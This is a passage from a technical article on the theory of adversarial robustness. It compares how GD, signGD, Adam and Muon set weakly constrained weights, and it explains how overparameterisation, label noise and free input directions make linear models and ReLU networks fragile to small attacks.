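or 1.15. This is the upper end of the range that Ma and colleagues derive for the case where |A| starts above |B| and σ₁² is less than a third of σ₀². The formula in the body of their paper has w₀*² in the numerator by mistake, which would limit the ratio to 1.04 in this example, well below what they measured. Their appendix has the correct w₁*².

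If |B| is already larger at the start, the free weight moves by √2|w₀*| and the ratio is 1 + 2w₀*²/(w₀*² + w₁*²). That condition also requires w₁* to be at least 2.4 times w₀*, so the ratio cannot exceed 9/7 (about 1.29). The first case has the same limit, so with three components signGD can do only moderate damage under an l2 budget. Ma and colleagues give no formula for longer signals, where many free components could move at once.

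Their conclusion that GD is always the more robust of the two in this setting depends on the free weight starting near zero. The free weight has no effect on the slopes, so signGD would subtract the same 4.32 from any starting value. If the free weight started at 4.32, signGD would bring it to zero, while GD would leave it at 4.32.

The weight can still drift when there is a little energy at the third frequency. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the extra slope is too small to change any sign in the calculation above, and the weight still ends near −4.30. The standard risk then has a single minimum, and according to earlier work that Ma and colleagues cite, signGD converges to such a minimum if its step size shrinks towards zero. But with a fixed step size, the oscillations of the flat weight overwhelm the small slope that would correct the error.

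### The ranking changes with the norm

In this example, GD gives lower adversarial risk than signGD under an l2 budget, but not under every budget. As before, the risk grows with the square of the dual norm of the weights, and the dual norm depends on the norm that defines the budget. Converted to pixels, the final weights are about (9.97, 2.87, −4.18) for GD and (8.20, 6.40, −5.94) for signGD.

| Attack budget | Norm of the pixel weights | GD | signGD | Risk of signGD relative to GD |
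|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | Length (l2) | 11.2 | 12.0 | 1.15 |
| l∞ | Sum of absolute values (l1) | 17.0 | 20.5 | 1.46 |
| l1 | Largest absolute value (l∞) | 10.0 | 8.2 | 0.68 |

SignGD has a higher risk under the l2 budget, and higher by a larger factor under the l∞ budget that many image attacks use. But its risk is about a third lower under an l1 budget, because it moves the free weight to −4.30, about three quarters of the way from zero to −5.77, the safest value for that budget.

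### Steepest descent and the margin

SignGD keeps the largest pixel weight small because it spreads each step evenly over the pixels. It is a form of steepest descent, which picks the step of a given length that reduces the loss fastest. The best step depends on the norm used to measure length. Under the l2 norm, it points directly down the slope, which gives GD. Under l∞, the length is the largest change in any single weight, so the best step moves every weight by that full amount, which gives signGD. Under l1, the best step changes only the weight with the steepest slope, which gives coordinate descent.

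Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, connect these norms to robustness in classification. They start from a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about linearly separable data, where some linear classifier labels every training example correctly. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the margin of a classifier is

min over i of yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ / ‖w‖.

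By the theorem, steepest descent on the exponential loss, the sum of exp(−yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩), brings the margin to its largest possible value. The margin is defined with the same norm that measures the steps. This holds for any starting weights if the step sizes stay below a certain bound.

A perturbation of size ε in the dual norm can lower yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ by at most ε‖w‖. The margin is therefore the perturbation size up to which every training example keeps its correct label. So among linear classifiers, signGD finds one that tolerates the largest possible l1 attacks, GD the largest l2 attacks, and coordinate descent the largest l∞ attacks.

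A training set with one signal, x = (3, 1, −1) with label +1, shows this. The signal contains none of the alternating pattern, since 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. The slope always points along x. Starting from zero, GD therefore keeps the weights proportional to x, signGD keeps them proportional to the signs of x, and coordinate descent changes only the first weight. The last three columns give the budget at which the signal reaches the boundary.

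| Optimiser | Weights proportional to | l1 budget | l2 budget | l∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignGD | (1, 1, −1) | **5.00** | 2.89 | 1.67 |
| GD | (3, 1, −1) | 3.67 | **3.32** | 2.20 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | **3.00** |

Each optimiser does best in the column for its matching attack. GD gives the alternating pattern no weight, signGD gives it a negative weight and coordinate descent gives it a positive one. In the regression example, the safest free weight also moved in the negative and positive directions for l1 and l∞ budgets, respectively. Faghri and colleagues found the same match between optimisers and attacks in simulations with more features than training examples, and the differences grew as they added features.

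The theorem does not cover the regression run, which uses squared error. The exponential loss never reaches zero, so the weights of a separating classifier keep growing and the starting weights become a smaller and smaller share of the total. With squared error, the weights stop at finite values, and any change the optimiser has made to the free weight by then remains. This is why signGD stopped at −4.30 in the example instead of reaching −5.77.

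Even in classification, the effect of a bad initial value for the free weight can fade slowly under GD, because GD never changes that weight and only makes the others larger. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) cites a convergence rate of 1/log t for GD. At that rate, squaring the number of steps only halves the remaining gap. The guarantee also covers only the training examples, so a new image may lie much closer to the boundary.

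### How well signGD stands in for Adam

Ma and colleagues cite earlier work showing mathematically that Adam follows the same path as signGD in the limit where the step size goes to zero and Adam's memory settings stay fixed. This happens because recent slopes are then almost identical, so averaging them changes little. But Ma and colleagues acknowledge that signGD trains deep networks poorly, so the two are not interchangeable in practice.

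*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam, like signGD, reaches the maximum l∞ margin when training a linear classifier on linearly separable data. The l∞ norm here measures the weights, so the classifier has the greatest tolerance to l1 attacks, not to l∞ attacks.

The proof requires a step size that shrinks to zero slowly enough for its sum over all steps to be infinite, and a non-zero initial gradient for every weight. A free frequency does not usually violate the second condition, because it is a combination of pixels whose individual gradients are non-zero. If the step size falls as t^(−a) with a below 2/3, the gap to the maximum margin closes at least as fast as t^(−a/2), which is much faster than GD's 1/log t.

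The proof also leaves out the stability constant, about 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the slopes are much smaller than this constant, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight and Adam behaves like GD. Earlier analyses that kept the constant therefore found that Adam maximises the l2 margin. In experiments, Fan and colleagues saw Adam move first towards the solution with the largest l∞ margin and later towards the one with the largest l2 margin, but the second stage needed unrealistically long training. They also extended the proof for Adam without the constant to any number of classes.

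Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, showed that the resemblance to signGD depends on how the step size changes during training (the learning-rate schedule). They consider step sizes proportional to t^α and networks in which multiplying all the weights by z multiplies the output by z^L. For a network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero) and no bias terms, L is the number of layers. The behaviour changes at α = 1/L − 1 and at α = 1/L − 1/2.

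| Layers L | Adam maximises the l∞ margin | It does so under an extra condition | No general l∞ bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α below 0 | α from 0 to 0.5 | α above 0.5 |
| 2 | α below −0.5 | α from −0.5 to 0 | α above 0 |
| 3 | α below −0.67 | α from −0.67 to −0.17 | α above −0.17 |

The extra condition is that the direction of the gradient converges, with no entry going to zero. For networks, "maximises" has a weaker meaning than for linear classifiers, because the weights approach a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a maximum but need not be the maximum.

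A linear model has one layer, so any decaying step size falls in the first column and the 2024 result stands. With three or more layers, a constant step size falls in the last column. The loss then shrinks too quickly for the running average of squared slopes to adjust. Large slopes from early in training dominate the average for every weight, and the ratios between the weights' denominators stop changing. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum in which each weight has its own fixed multiplier. It maximises a weighted l2 margin whose weighting depends on the run. Gronich and Vardi prove that, for deep linear networks in this regime, no non-constant convex measure of simplicity can describe the outcome of every run.

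In three-layer ReLU networks that separated even from odd digits in 1,024 MNIST images, the step-size schedule t^(−0.7) gave the largest l∞ margin, as predicted. Constant and slowly decaying step sizes gave small margins that shrank over time, and the schedules in between gave intermediate margins. The order stayed the same with a stability constant of 10⁻⁸ and an ordinary initialisation.

Adam can still move free frequencies after the denominators stop changing, because unequal multipliers on the pixels have much the same effect as taking signs. For example, a slope of (3, 1, −1) contains none of the alternating pattern. If the middle pixel's multiplier is twice that of the others, the step is proportional to (3, 2, −1), which contains −0.82 of the alternating pattern. The early slopes determine the multipliers, so they also influence which free frequencies gain weight and in which direction.

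The margins in these network results are computed by dividing by a norm of all the network's parameters. That norm directly bounds the effect of a perturbation on the output in a linear model but not in a deeper network, so a large l∞ margin in a deeper network does not guarantee the greatest tolerance to l1 attacks on the image.

### What is proved for Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It takes a running average of the gradient matrix and writes it as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values (the amounts by which the matrix stretches along its main directions). It then steps along UVᵀ, which sets every non-zero singular value to 1. This is called orthogonalisation. Gronich and Vardi describe an idealised Muon as spectral descent with momentum, where spectral descent is steepest descent in the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value.

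Fan and colleagues proved that, on separable data and with suitably decaying steps, spectral descent maximises the spectral-norm margin of a multiclass linear classifier. The gap to the maximum margin shrinks as 1/√t. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) covers steepest descent in any norm for ReLU networks without bias terms or skip connections. In the limit of infinitely small steps, a smoothed version of the margin starts to increase once the network fits its training data, and the weights approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin. Neither proof includes Muon's momentum.

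For a linear classifier, a perturbation of l2 length ε can change the difference between two class scores by at most √2 · ε times the spectral norm of the weights. A spectral margin of γ therefore protects every training example against l2 perturbations shorter than γ/√2. This is only a lower bound on robustness, so it does not imply that spectral descent is the most robust choice for l2.

Spectral descent, like GD, leaves free components unchanged. Each row of a linear classifier's gradient matrix is a weighted sum of training inputs, which have no component at a free frequency. The columns of V lie in the span of those rows, so the step UVᵀ has no component at that frequency either. Averaging gradients over time does not change this. With a single output, the gradient matrix has only one row, and spectral descent reduces to GD with steps of fixed length. On the three-pixel problem, it would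 leave the free weight at 0.02.

Orthogonalisation, however, removes the differences in gradient size that make weakly constrained components slow to learn under GD. If a gradient matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.001, both become 1 in the step. The model can then learn a direction with very little energy as fast as one with a lot. This helps if the direction carries information about the label, but if its small gradient is mostly sampling noise, the optimiser takes a full-sized step along that noise.

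## Free frequencies that come from having too few samples

A frequency component can carry energy in the population and still have a free weight in training, because a model learns from a finite sample. Each training example gives one equation for the weights. With d weights and only n examples, at least d − n directions remain undetermined.

Suppose the alternating pattern in the three-pixel problem has a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of zero. The population then fixes all three weights at (5, 10, 0). But if the training set contains only two signals, with frequency components (0.1, 0.05, 0.001) and (0.1, −0.05, 0.001), adding any multiple of (−0.01, 0, 1) to the weights leaves both outputs unchanged. The weights (4.9, 10, 10) therefore fit the sample exactly. Their population standard risk, including the errors in both the flat and alternating weights, is ½(0.1² × 0.01 + 10² × 0.000001)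 = 0.0001. This is 0.04 per cent of 0.25, the risk of always answering zero.

The undetermined direction is almost purely the alternating pattern, because that pattern is so weak that a tiny change in the flat weight offsets it. This direction depends on the particular examples, unlike a component with no energy in the population, and a third signal would normally remove it. Models with more features than examples always have this problem, but a linear model on CIFAR-10 pixels need not, because it has 3,072 weights and 50,000 training images.

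### Waves that agree at every training point

With evenly spaced inputs, we can list exactly which frequencies a sample leaves undetermined. For example, the wave cos(4πx) and the constant function 1 both equal 1 at the four points −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, but the wave equals −1 halfway between neighboring points. Two waves that have the same value at every sample point are called aliases. For any even number n of evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, the waves cos(nπx), cos(2nπx), cos(3nπx) and so on are all aliases of the constant.

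*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) used such waves to study models that fit their training data exactly. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) extended the approach to adversarial attacks. In the 2021 paper, the input is a single number x, and the correct label is +1 everywhere. "Frequency" here means how quickly the output varies as x changes, not a pattern inside an image. The model is a weighted sum of B features (a constant, sines and cosines), where B is much larger than the number of training samples, n. Every feature has the same average energy over the interval, so the full population would constrain every weight. The adversary can change the features only by shifting x.

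Many choices of the weights wᵢ fit the n labels. Narang and colleagues choose the minimum-norm one, which has the smallest sum of wᵢ²/λᵢ. A larger λᵢ means a smaller penalty for using feature i. The constant feature has the value λ₁, and all the other features share a smaller value, λ. Gradient descent on the squared error finds this solution if it starts from zero and the features are scaled accordingly.

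At the training points, the constant and its N ≈ B/2n aliases are all equal to 1 (apart from scaling), so their contributions have to add up to 1. Squaring makes one large weight more expensive than many small ones, so the cheapest fit divides the signal among them. The constant keeps a share

s = λ₁/(λ₁ + 2Nλ),

and each alias receives b = (1 − s)/N. All other weights are zero. (Narang and colleagues print √2λ₁ instead of λ₁ in the denominator, which would make the fitted values at the training points less than 1. The difference vanishes in the regime where the attacks succeed.)

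### Why the fit is positive almost everywhere but dips beside the data

The aliases all peak together at the training points and mostly cancel elsewhere. If x is the distance from a training point, the fitted function is

f(x) = s − b/2 + (b/2) · sin((N + ½)nπx)/sin(nπx/2).

With n = 100, B = 10,000 and λ₁ about ten times λ, there are 50 aliases. The constant's share is 0.091 and each alias's share is 0.018. At a training point, f is 1. Midway between two training points, the last term has size b/2, which is only 0.009, so f stays positive and the predicted label is correct.

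Close to a training point, the last term drops below zero before decaying. This resembles the Gibbs phenomenon, the overshoot that appears when a finite sum of waves approximates a sudden jump. The first dip reaches about −0.22(1 − s), and adding more aliases makes it narrower but barely shallower. With many aliases, f is therefore negative in the dip if s is below about 0.18. In the example, f falls to −0.12 at a distance of 0.0003 from each training point. The training points are 0.02 apart, so every input is within 0.01 of one, and a shift of at most 0.01, or 1/n, can move any input into a dip.

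To see what happens as the sample grows, Narang and colleagues set B = n^p and make λ₁ about n^(p−q), with λ close to 1. The constant's share is then approximately 1/(1 + n^(q−1)). It tends to 1 if q is below 1 and to 0 if q is above 1. For p = 2, the formula gives:

| q | n | Constant's share | Mean squared error | Wrong labels | Wrong labels under shifts up to 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.007 | 0% | 0% |
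| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 0.091 | 0.83 | 1.7% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.2% | 100% |

Narang and colleagues prove that whenever 1 < q < p, the classification error tends to 0 while the adversarial error at shifts of order 1/n tends to 1. Under much smaller shifts, of order 1/B, the adversarial error also tends to 0.

Regression fails in the same regime because the cosines average to zero, so the average value of f is s when it should be 1. As s tends to 0, the squared error approaches 1, which is the error of a model that always outputs zero. Classification needs only the correct sign, and f has the correct sign at most inputs even when s is very small.

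The labels contain no noise, and the model can represent the true function exactly by giving the constant all the weight. That solution fits the training data and is perfectly robust. The minimum-norm rule selects a fragile solution instead, because the constant and its aliases have the same values at the training points.

### How much depends on the even spacing

With training points placed at random, the adversarial error in simulations approached 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, instead of 100 per cent. About 37 per cent of inputs then have no training point within 1/n. Narang and colleagues also saw dips beside the training points when they replaced the waves with Legendre polynomials. They proved that enough random mixtures of the waves give the same limits. With few mixtures, the adversarial examples were no longer concentrated near the training points.

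This concentration makes classification easier in the Fourier model than with independent Gaussian features, which Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) studied in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*. With Gaussian features, the unwanted part of the fit affects all inputs alike. Its typical size is about n^(−(p−1)/2), while the surviving signal is about n^(−(q−1)), so classification succeeds only if q − 1 is less than (p − 1)/2. For p = 2, q must be below 1.5, compared with below 2 for the Fourier features.

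Muthukumar and colleagues also proved that, with enough surplus features, the minimum-norm fit is identical to the maximum-margin classifier, so squared error and a standard classification loss give the same final weights.

### Fitting noise with many weak directions

Training targets often contain random errors, known as label noise. A model that fits these noisy targets exactly can still predict well on new data, which is called benign overfitting. It typically requires a few strong directions that carry the signal and many weak ones, called the tail, that absorb the noise. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that this arrangement can make a linear model extremely sensitive to l2 attacks.

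A simplified tail shows why. Suppose it has m directions, each with variance v, and the label noise has variance τ². The tail part of each training input has squared length of about mv, and the tail parts of different inputs are nearly at right angles. The cheapest way to fit an error ξ in one target is to add ξ/(mv) times that input's tail part to the weights. This adds ξ²/(mv) to their squared length. For n examples, the total is

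nτ²/(mv).

A new input's tail part is nearly at right angles to those of the training inputs, so the fitted noise adds only nτ²/m to the expected squared error on that input. More tail directions reduce this added error. Making them weaker leaves it unchanged but increases the length of the weight vector.

For example, let n = 1,000, τ² = 0.01, m = 100,000 and v = 10⁻⁶. The excess squared error is 0.0001, or 1 per cent of the noise variance. But the squared length of the weights is 100, so an attack of size ε = 0.01 adds at least ε² × 100 = 0.01, which is 100 times the excess error. This ratio is ε²/v, so it depends on how the attack budget compares with the standard deviation, as it did for weakly constrained components in the population.

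Hao and Zhang replace mv with T, the total variance of a tail whose directions can have different variances. If the noise variance is much larger than T/n, the standard risk of the minimum-norm model tends to zero while its adversarial risk grows without limit for any fixed budget.

In one of their examples, the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the noise variance is 1/log n, so nτ²/T grows only as n^(1/4)/log n. Photographs have roughly this spectrum when power falls as 1/f², because the number of two-dimensional patterns up to frequency f grows as f². But the example needs exp(n^(3/4)) directions, about 10⁷⁷ for a thousand training inputs, so it can't be used to estimate the effect for real images.

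A ridge penalty shortens the weights but also shrinks the signal. Under further conditions, Hao and Zhang prove that for every size of penalty

(standard risk with ridge)/(‖w*‖² × standard risk without ridge) + (adversarial risk with ridge)/ε²

tends to infinity. Either the adversarial risk diverges or the standard risk becomes arbitrarily many times larger than it was without the penalty. Hao and Zhang describe this as showing that the two risks cannot both be small. The formula is weaker than that, because it allows a penalty under which the standard risk still tends to zero, but more slowly.

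The conditions require that the variances and the true weights fall off slowly and that the noise does not drown out the signal. If either the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, a model that keeps only the strongest directions can have both low standard risk and good robustness.

Fitting noise does not always cause this damage. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) shows that classifiers trained on attacked examples can fit wrong labels and still come close to the best possible standard and adversarial risk under moderate attacks. The inputs have substantial noise variance on average across the features, so the tail is not weak. But the training method and the task also differ from Hao and Zhang's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tail.

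Benign overfitting can also occur with norms other than l2. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) proves similar bounds on standard risk for models that fit the data with the smallest lp norm, for any fixed p above 1, including p = ∞.

### Attacks that move an input onto a noisy example

Label noise can also cause sharp local errors in nonlinear models. If a model reproduces a wrong target exactly, an adversary can move a nearby input onto that training point and get the wrong output. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that no method that fits noisy data exactly can avoid this. For inputs that fill a d-dimensional cube, the adversarial risk stops converging to zero once the perturbation reaches order n^(−1/d).

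One test used 80 noisy samples of the curve x³ − x. A method that fits the data exactly, but is designed to generalise well, had a median loss of 0.093 without an attack and 0.827 when an attack could move each input by 0.05. For a smoothing method that did not fit the noise, the loss rose only from 0.072 to 0.158. More data can make exact fitting worse, because an attack can then reach more noisy points.

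Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, found the same spikes at noisy training points in an idealised limit of wide neural networks. They also proved that early stopping can achieve the best possible rate for adversarial risk.

This mechanism is much weaker in high dimensions. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, almost the full side of the cube. Photographs do not fill the cube, so this calculation does not rule out such attacks on them. However, the theorem does not explain why tiny perturbations would succeed.

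### Classification errors in the tail of the spectrum

Errors in a linear classifier's weights can have little effect on standard risk when they lie in low-variance directions, whether or not label noise caused them. Vilucchio and colleagues compare two classifiers on Gaussian inputs whose variance in direction i falls as i^(−β). The true label depends only on the direction with the most variance. The two weight vectors have the same length and the same correlation, 0.5, with the true weights. One classifier has its errors in the next ten directions, and the other has them in the lower-variance directions after those.

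The following comparison of the two uses 1,000 directions, β = 1 and variances that average 1. Each attack has an l2 budget of 1, about 3 per cent of the typical length of an input, and leaves the true model's output unchanged.

| Location of the errors | Wrong labels without an attack | Inputs on which an attack can change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Next ten directions | 21% | 9.4% |
| Tail | 3.7% | 11.8% |

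The tail classifier makes far fewer ordinary errors but is somewhat easier to attack. The wrong weights are equally large in both classifiers, so an attack can shift their outputs by the same amount. The tail adds less variance to the output, which leaves more inputs close to the boundary. The difference in vulnerability is modest here because the strongest direction accounts for most of the output's variance in both classifiers.

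Vilucchio and colleagues chose these weights by hand. Their analysis of trained classifiers uses inputs with equal variance in every direction, so it does not show that training puts errors in the tail.

### What remains without label noise

In linear regression, Hao and Zhang's divergence requires label noise. Without it, the minimum-norm fit is the projection of the true weights w* onto the space spanned by the training inputs. This projection is no longer than w*, so an l2 attack of size ε can change the output by at most ε‖w*‖.

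Fitting the training data exactly can still reduce robustness. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies noiseless regression on inputs with equal variance in every direction. It allows only perturbations at right angles to the true weight vector, which has length 1. With eight times as many dimensions as examples, the minimum-norm fit recovers one eighth of the true weight vector and adds an error at right angles to it.

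Its standard risk is 0.875, slightly better than the risk of 1 for a model that always outputs zero. Under attacks of size 0.4, its risk is 1.09, which is worse than the zero model's. A ridge penalty helps because it reduces the error at right angles to the true weights faster than it increases the error along them. But the standard risk is high throughout, so this example does not show an accurate model that fails only under attack.

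The Fourier model is such a case for classification, and it is consistent with the limit on noiseless regression. Its fitted values stay between about −0.22 and 1, so the squared error cannot exceed about 1.5 even under attack. The attack changes almost every label because the model retains so little of the constant that a modest drop in the fitted value reverses its sign.

In high-dimensional classification, too, noiseless labels do not guarantee the right weights. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that when the number of examples n grows in proportion to the dimension d, even the best possible estimator remains slightly misaligned with the true weights, unless those weights have special structure such as sparsity. The estimator's ordinary error falls in proportion to d/n but stays above zero at any fixed ratio, so some inputs always remain vulnerable to attack.

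## Free input directions in neural networks

In a linear model, gradient descent never changes the weight of a free component, because every update is a combination of training inputs. The same is true of the first layer of a neural network, even though the network as a whole is not linear.

### Why orthogonal weights keep their initial values

A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons computes

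N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩).

Neuron i is active when ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ is positive. For a training input x with label y of +1 or −1, the loss is L(yN(x)). If neuron i is active, the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

L′(yN(x)) · y · uᵢ · x,

and otherwise it is zero. Everything before the x is a single number, so the slope is a multiple of the input. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace P, every update lies in P too, and the part of wᵢ at right angles to P never changes. The same holds for SGD and for the first layer of a deeper fully connected network, but not for Adam, which can move free weights.

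These leftover weights have no effect on inputs in P, but they determine how the output changes when an adversary moves an input out of P. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculate the size of this change in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They train only the first layer, fix each uᵢ at 1/√m or −1/√m, and draw the initial entries of wᵢ from a Gaussian with variance 1/d. P has d − ℓ dimensions, so the data has no component in the other ℓ.

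For an input that activates k neurons, the orthogonal part of the network's gradient is the sum of k leftover weight vectors, each multiplied by its uᵢ. Each of the ℓ missing coordinates of this sum has variance k/(md), so the typical length is

√((k/m) · (ℓ/d)).

Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least 1/√2 times this value with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For inputs with d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, and half the neurons active, the typical length is 0.01 if one dimension is missing, 0.22 if a tenth of them are, and 0.68 if 2,856 are. Removing 2,856 dimensions leaves only the 216 directions that hold 95 per cent of CIFAR-10's variance.

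If the network's output is 5, a gradient of 0.68 suggests that a perturbation of length 7 would reach the boundary. That is small compared with the length of an input whose entries are about 1, which is √3,072, or about 55. The figure of 7 is only an estimate, because the perturbation can switch neurons on or off along the way.

To prove that the label changes, Melamed and colleagues use a different direction from the gradient. For an input with positive output, they add up the leftover weights of all neurons with negative uᵢ and subtract those of all neurons with positive uᵢ. Moving along this direction raises the input to every negative neuron and lowers the input to every positive one, provided that the leftover vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. The output therefore falls. The direction is the same for every input in P, except that its sign reverses when the output is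 negative. With high probability, a perturbation of length at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

changes the label, where k′ counts the active neurons whose uᵢ has the opposite sign to the output.

The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which Melamed and colleagues describe as a limitation of their technique. For d = 3,072 and ℓ = 2,856, the network can have at most eight neurons. If a quarter of the neurons count towards k′, the guaranteed perturbation length is 47 times the output, which is longer than the input once the output exceeds 1.2. The theorem therefore describes how the perturbation scales in very high dimensions, and the gradient estimate is more informative for networks of ordinary size.

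### Do the leftover weights matter after long training?

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that this vulnerability disappears if training continues to convergence. As in linear classification, the trained weights keep growing under logistic or exponential loss, so the starting weights' share of the total shrinks toward zero. In the limit, each neuron's weight vector points in the direction of a weighted sum of training inputs, which has no part orthogonal to P. An attack along the leftover weights therefore has to get larger as training continues.

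This growth is very slow. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network with two neurons and a single input variable, trained on one example at −1 and one at 1. The most robust boundary is at 0. After t steps of gradient descent, the boundary's position is a term that tends to a constant set by the initial weights, divided by a term that grows as log t, so it approaches 0 at the same 1/log t rate as in linear classification. This network has no free direction, but the effect of its initial weights fades for the same reason as in Haldar and colleagues' argument. Leftover weights can therefore still matter after a realistic amount of training.

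### The gap between input dimension and data dimension

Haldar and colleagues propose a different source of vulnerability, which remains after training converges. Their data form k clusters, each with a single label. The informative part of an input lies in a d-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional input space, so the gap is g = D − d. Each cluster also has its own random offset, with variance τ² in each of the D coordinates. The trained weights outside the informative subspace are then weighted sums of these offsets plus some noise. An adversary can exploit these weights by moving an input along the offsets, with signs that match the cluster labels.

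Up to a constant factor, the l2 length needed for this attack is at most

d / (c√(k · g · τ²)),

where c is the share of clusters in the smaller class. The theorem's assumptions require τ² to shrink at least as fast as d/D. If it shrinks exactly that fast, the bound levels off at √(d/k)/c as the gap grows, which is comparable to the bound for attacks within the informative subspace. The l∞ bound falls towards zero, roughly as √(log g/g). Much of that fall comes from the choice of norm, since a perturbation of fixed l2 length changes each coordinate less when it is spread over more of them.

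All the points in a cluster share an offset and a label, so the offset predicts the label and training gives it weight. The offset is therefore closer to a non-robust feature and is not a free component. In Haldar and colleagues' simulations, smaller initial weights improved robustness only slightly, which is consistent with the offsets causing most of the vulnerability in these data.

Their experiments on images do not distinguish between the two explanations. In one, every MNIST digit was given a grey border, which enlarged the image from 28 to, for example, 34 pixels a side and added dimensions but no information. As the border widened, smaller l2 attacks fooled a convolutional network, until the required size levelled off. But a convolutional network applies the same first-layer filters to the border and the digit, so the border has no first-layer weights of its own that could stay at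 their initial values.

Another test used photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The networks all reached about 99 per cent accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to l∞ attacks. One estimate of the data's dimension stayed between 20.9 and 22.8 while the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200. By contrast, Tanay and Griffin found that attacks on linear classifiers of enlarged digits needed about the same change per pixel at both sizes. However, the larger photographs also contained finer detail, some of which may predict the label, and the networks were trained with Adam, to which the subspace argument does not apply.

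### Where a curved data surface breaks the argument

The subspace argument works only if some direction is perpendicular to every training input. If the data lie on a curved surface, a direction can be perpendicular to the surface at one point and tangent to it at another. A circle in a plane, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, but its points span the whole plane, so updates from different points can change a neuron's weights in any direction within the plane.

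Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to separate two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3. They placed the circles in spaces of increasing dimension and measured the angle between each attack and the normal space, which contains all directions at right angles to the circle at the attacked point. Most attacks lay within 10 degrees of the normal space. When the normal space has many dimensions, a random direction is also likely to lie that close, so the last column gives the share expected by chance.

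| Dimensions of the normal space | Attacks within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The angles are strong evidence only in the first two rows. In the first row, no direction is free, and the only normal direction is along the radius, towards or away from the other circle. An attack that leaves the data surface can therefore be an attack towards the other class. In the other rows, the normal space includes both the radial direction and the free dimensions, and the angle does not distinguish between them.

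The networks became steadily less robust on average as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added free dimensions, even though the gap between the circles stayed the same. This is a better indication that the free dimensions matter. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, still labelled almost all of the attacked inputs correctly.

For photographs, the curvature is substantial. Haldar and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 has between 9 and 32 dimensions locally, depending on the method, but it takes 216 directions to capture 95 per cent of the variance. The remaining 5 per cent is spread thinly over most of the other 2,856 directions. These directions are weakly constrained rather than free, so gradient descent changes their weights, but slowly. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when networks trained on curved surfaces have small adversarial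 perturbations at right angles to the surface.

### Fragile networks without free directions

Training can also produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists and no free direction is involved. Suppose the training set has m mutually orthogonal inputs of length √d, half in each class. A network can classify them by giving each example xⱼ its own neuron, with weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. The neuron's input is then 1 on that example and −1 on every other, so only one neuron is active at each training point. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that an attack on this network needs a perturbation longer than √d/4.

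A network with two neurons can also output 1 on every positive training example and −1 on every negative one. One neuron's weights are the sum of the positive examples divided by d, the other's are the sum of the negative examples divided by d, and the network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. But an adversary can move an input a short distance along every training example at once, and the effects add up. Subtracting (1/m)Σyᵢxᵢ from a positive example brings it to the boundary, and this perturbation has length √(d/m). With d = 3,072 and m = 1,000, that is 1.8, compared with at least 13.9 for the network with one neuron per example.

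The averaging network produces the same outputs with much less total weight, and gradient training favours smaller weights. Vardi and colleagues study gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on two-layer ReLU networks with logistic or exponential loss. If the loss reaches zero, the weights approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. They prove that every such network is fragile in the same way as the averaging network: a perturbation along Σyᵢxᵢ, with length at most a constant times √(d/m) for balanced classes, changes the network's label for every training example. The result holds for any width and any starting weights.

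The perturbation is a sum of training inputs, so it lies within their span. It moves the input along directions that carry information about the label, and setting the weights on free components to zero would not prevent this.

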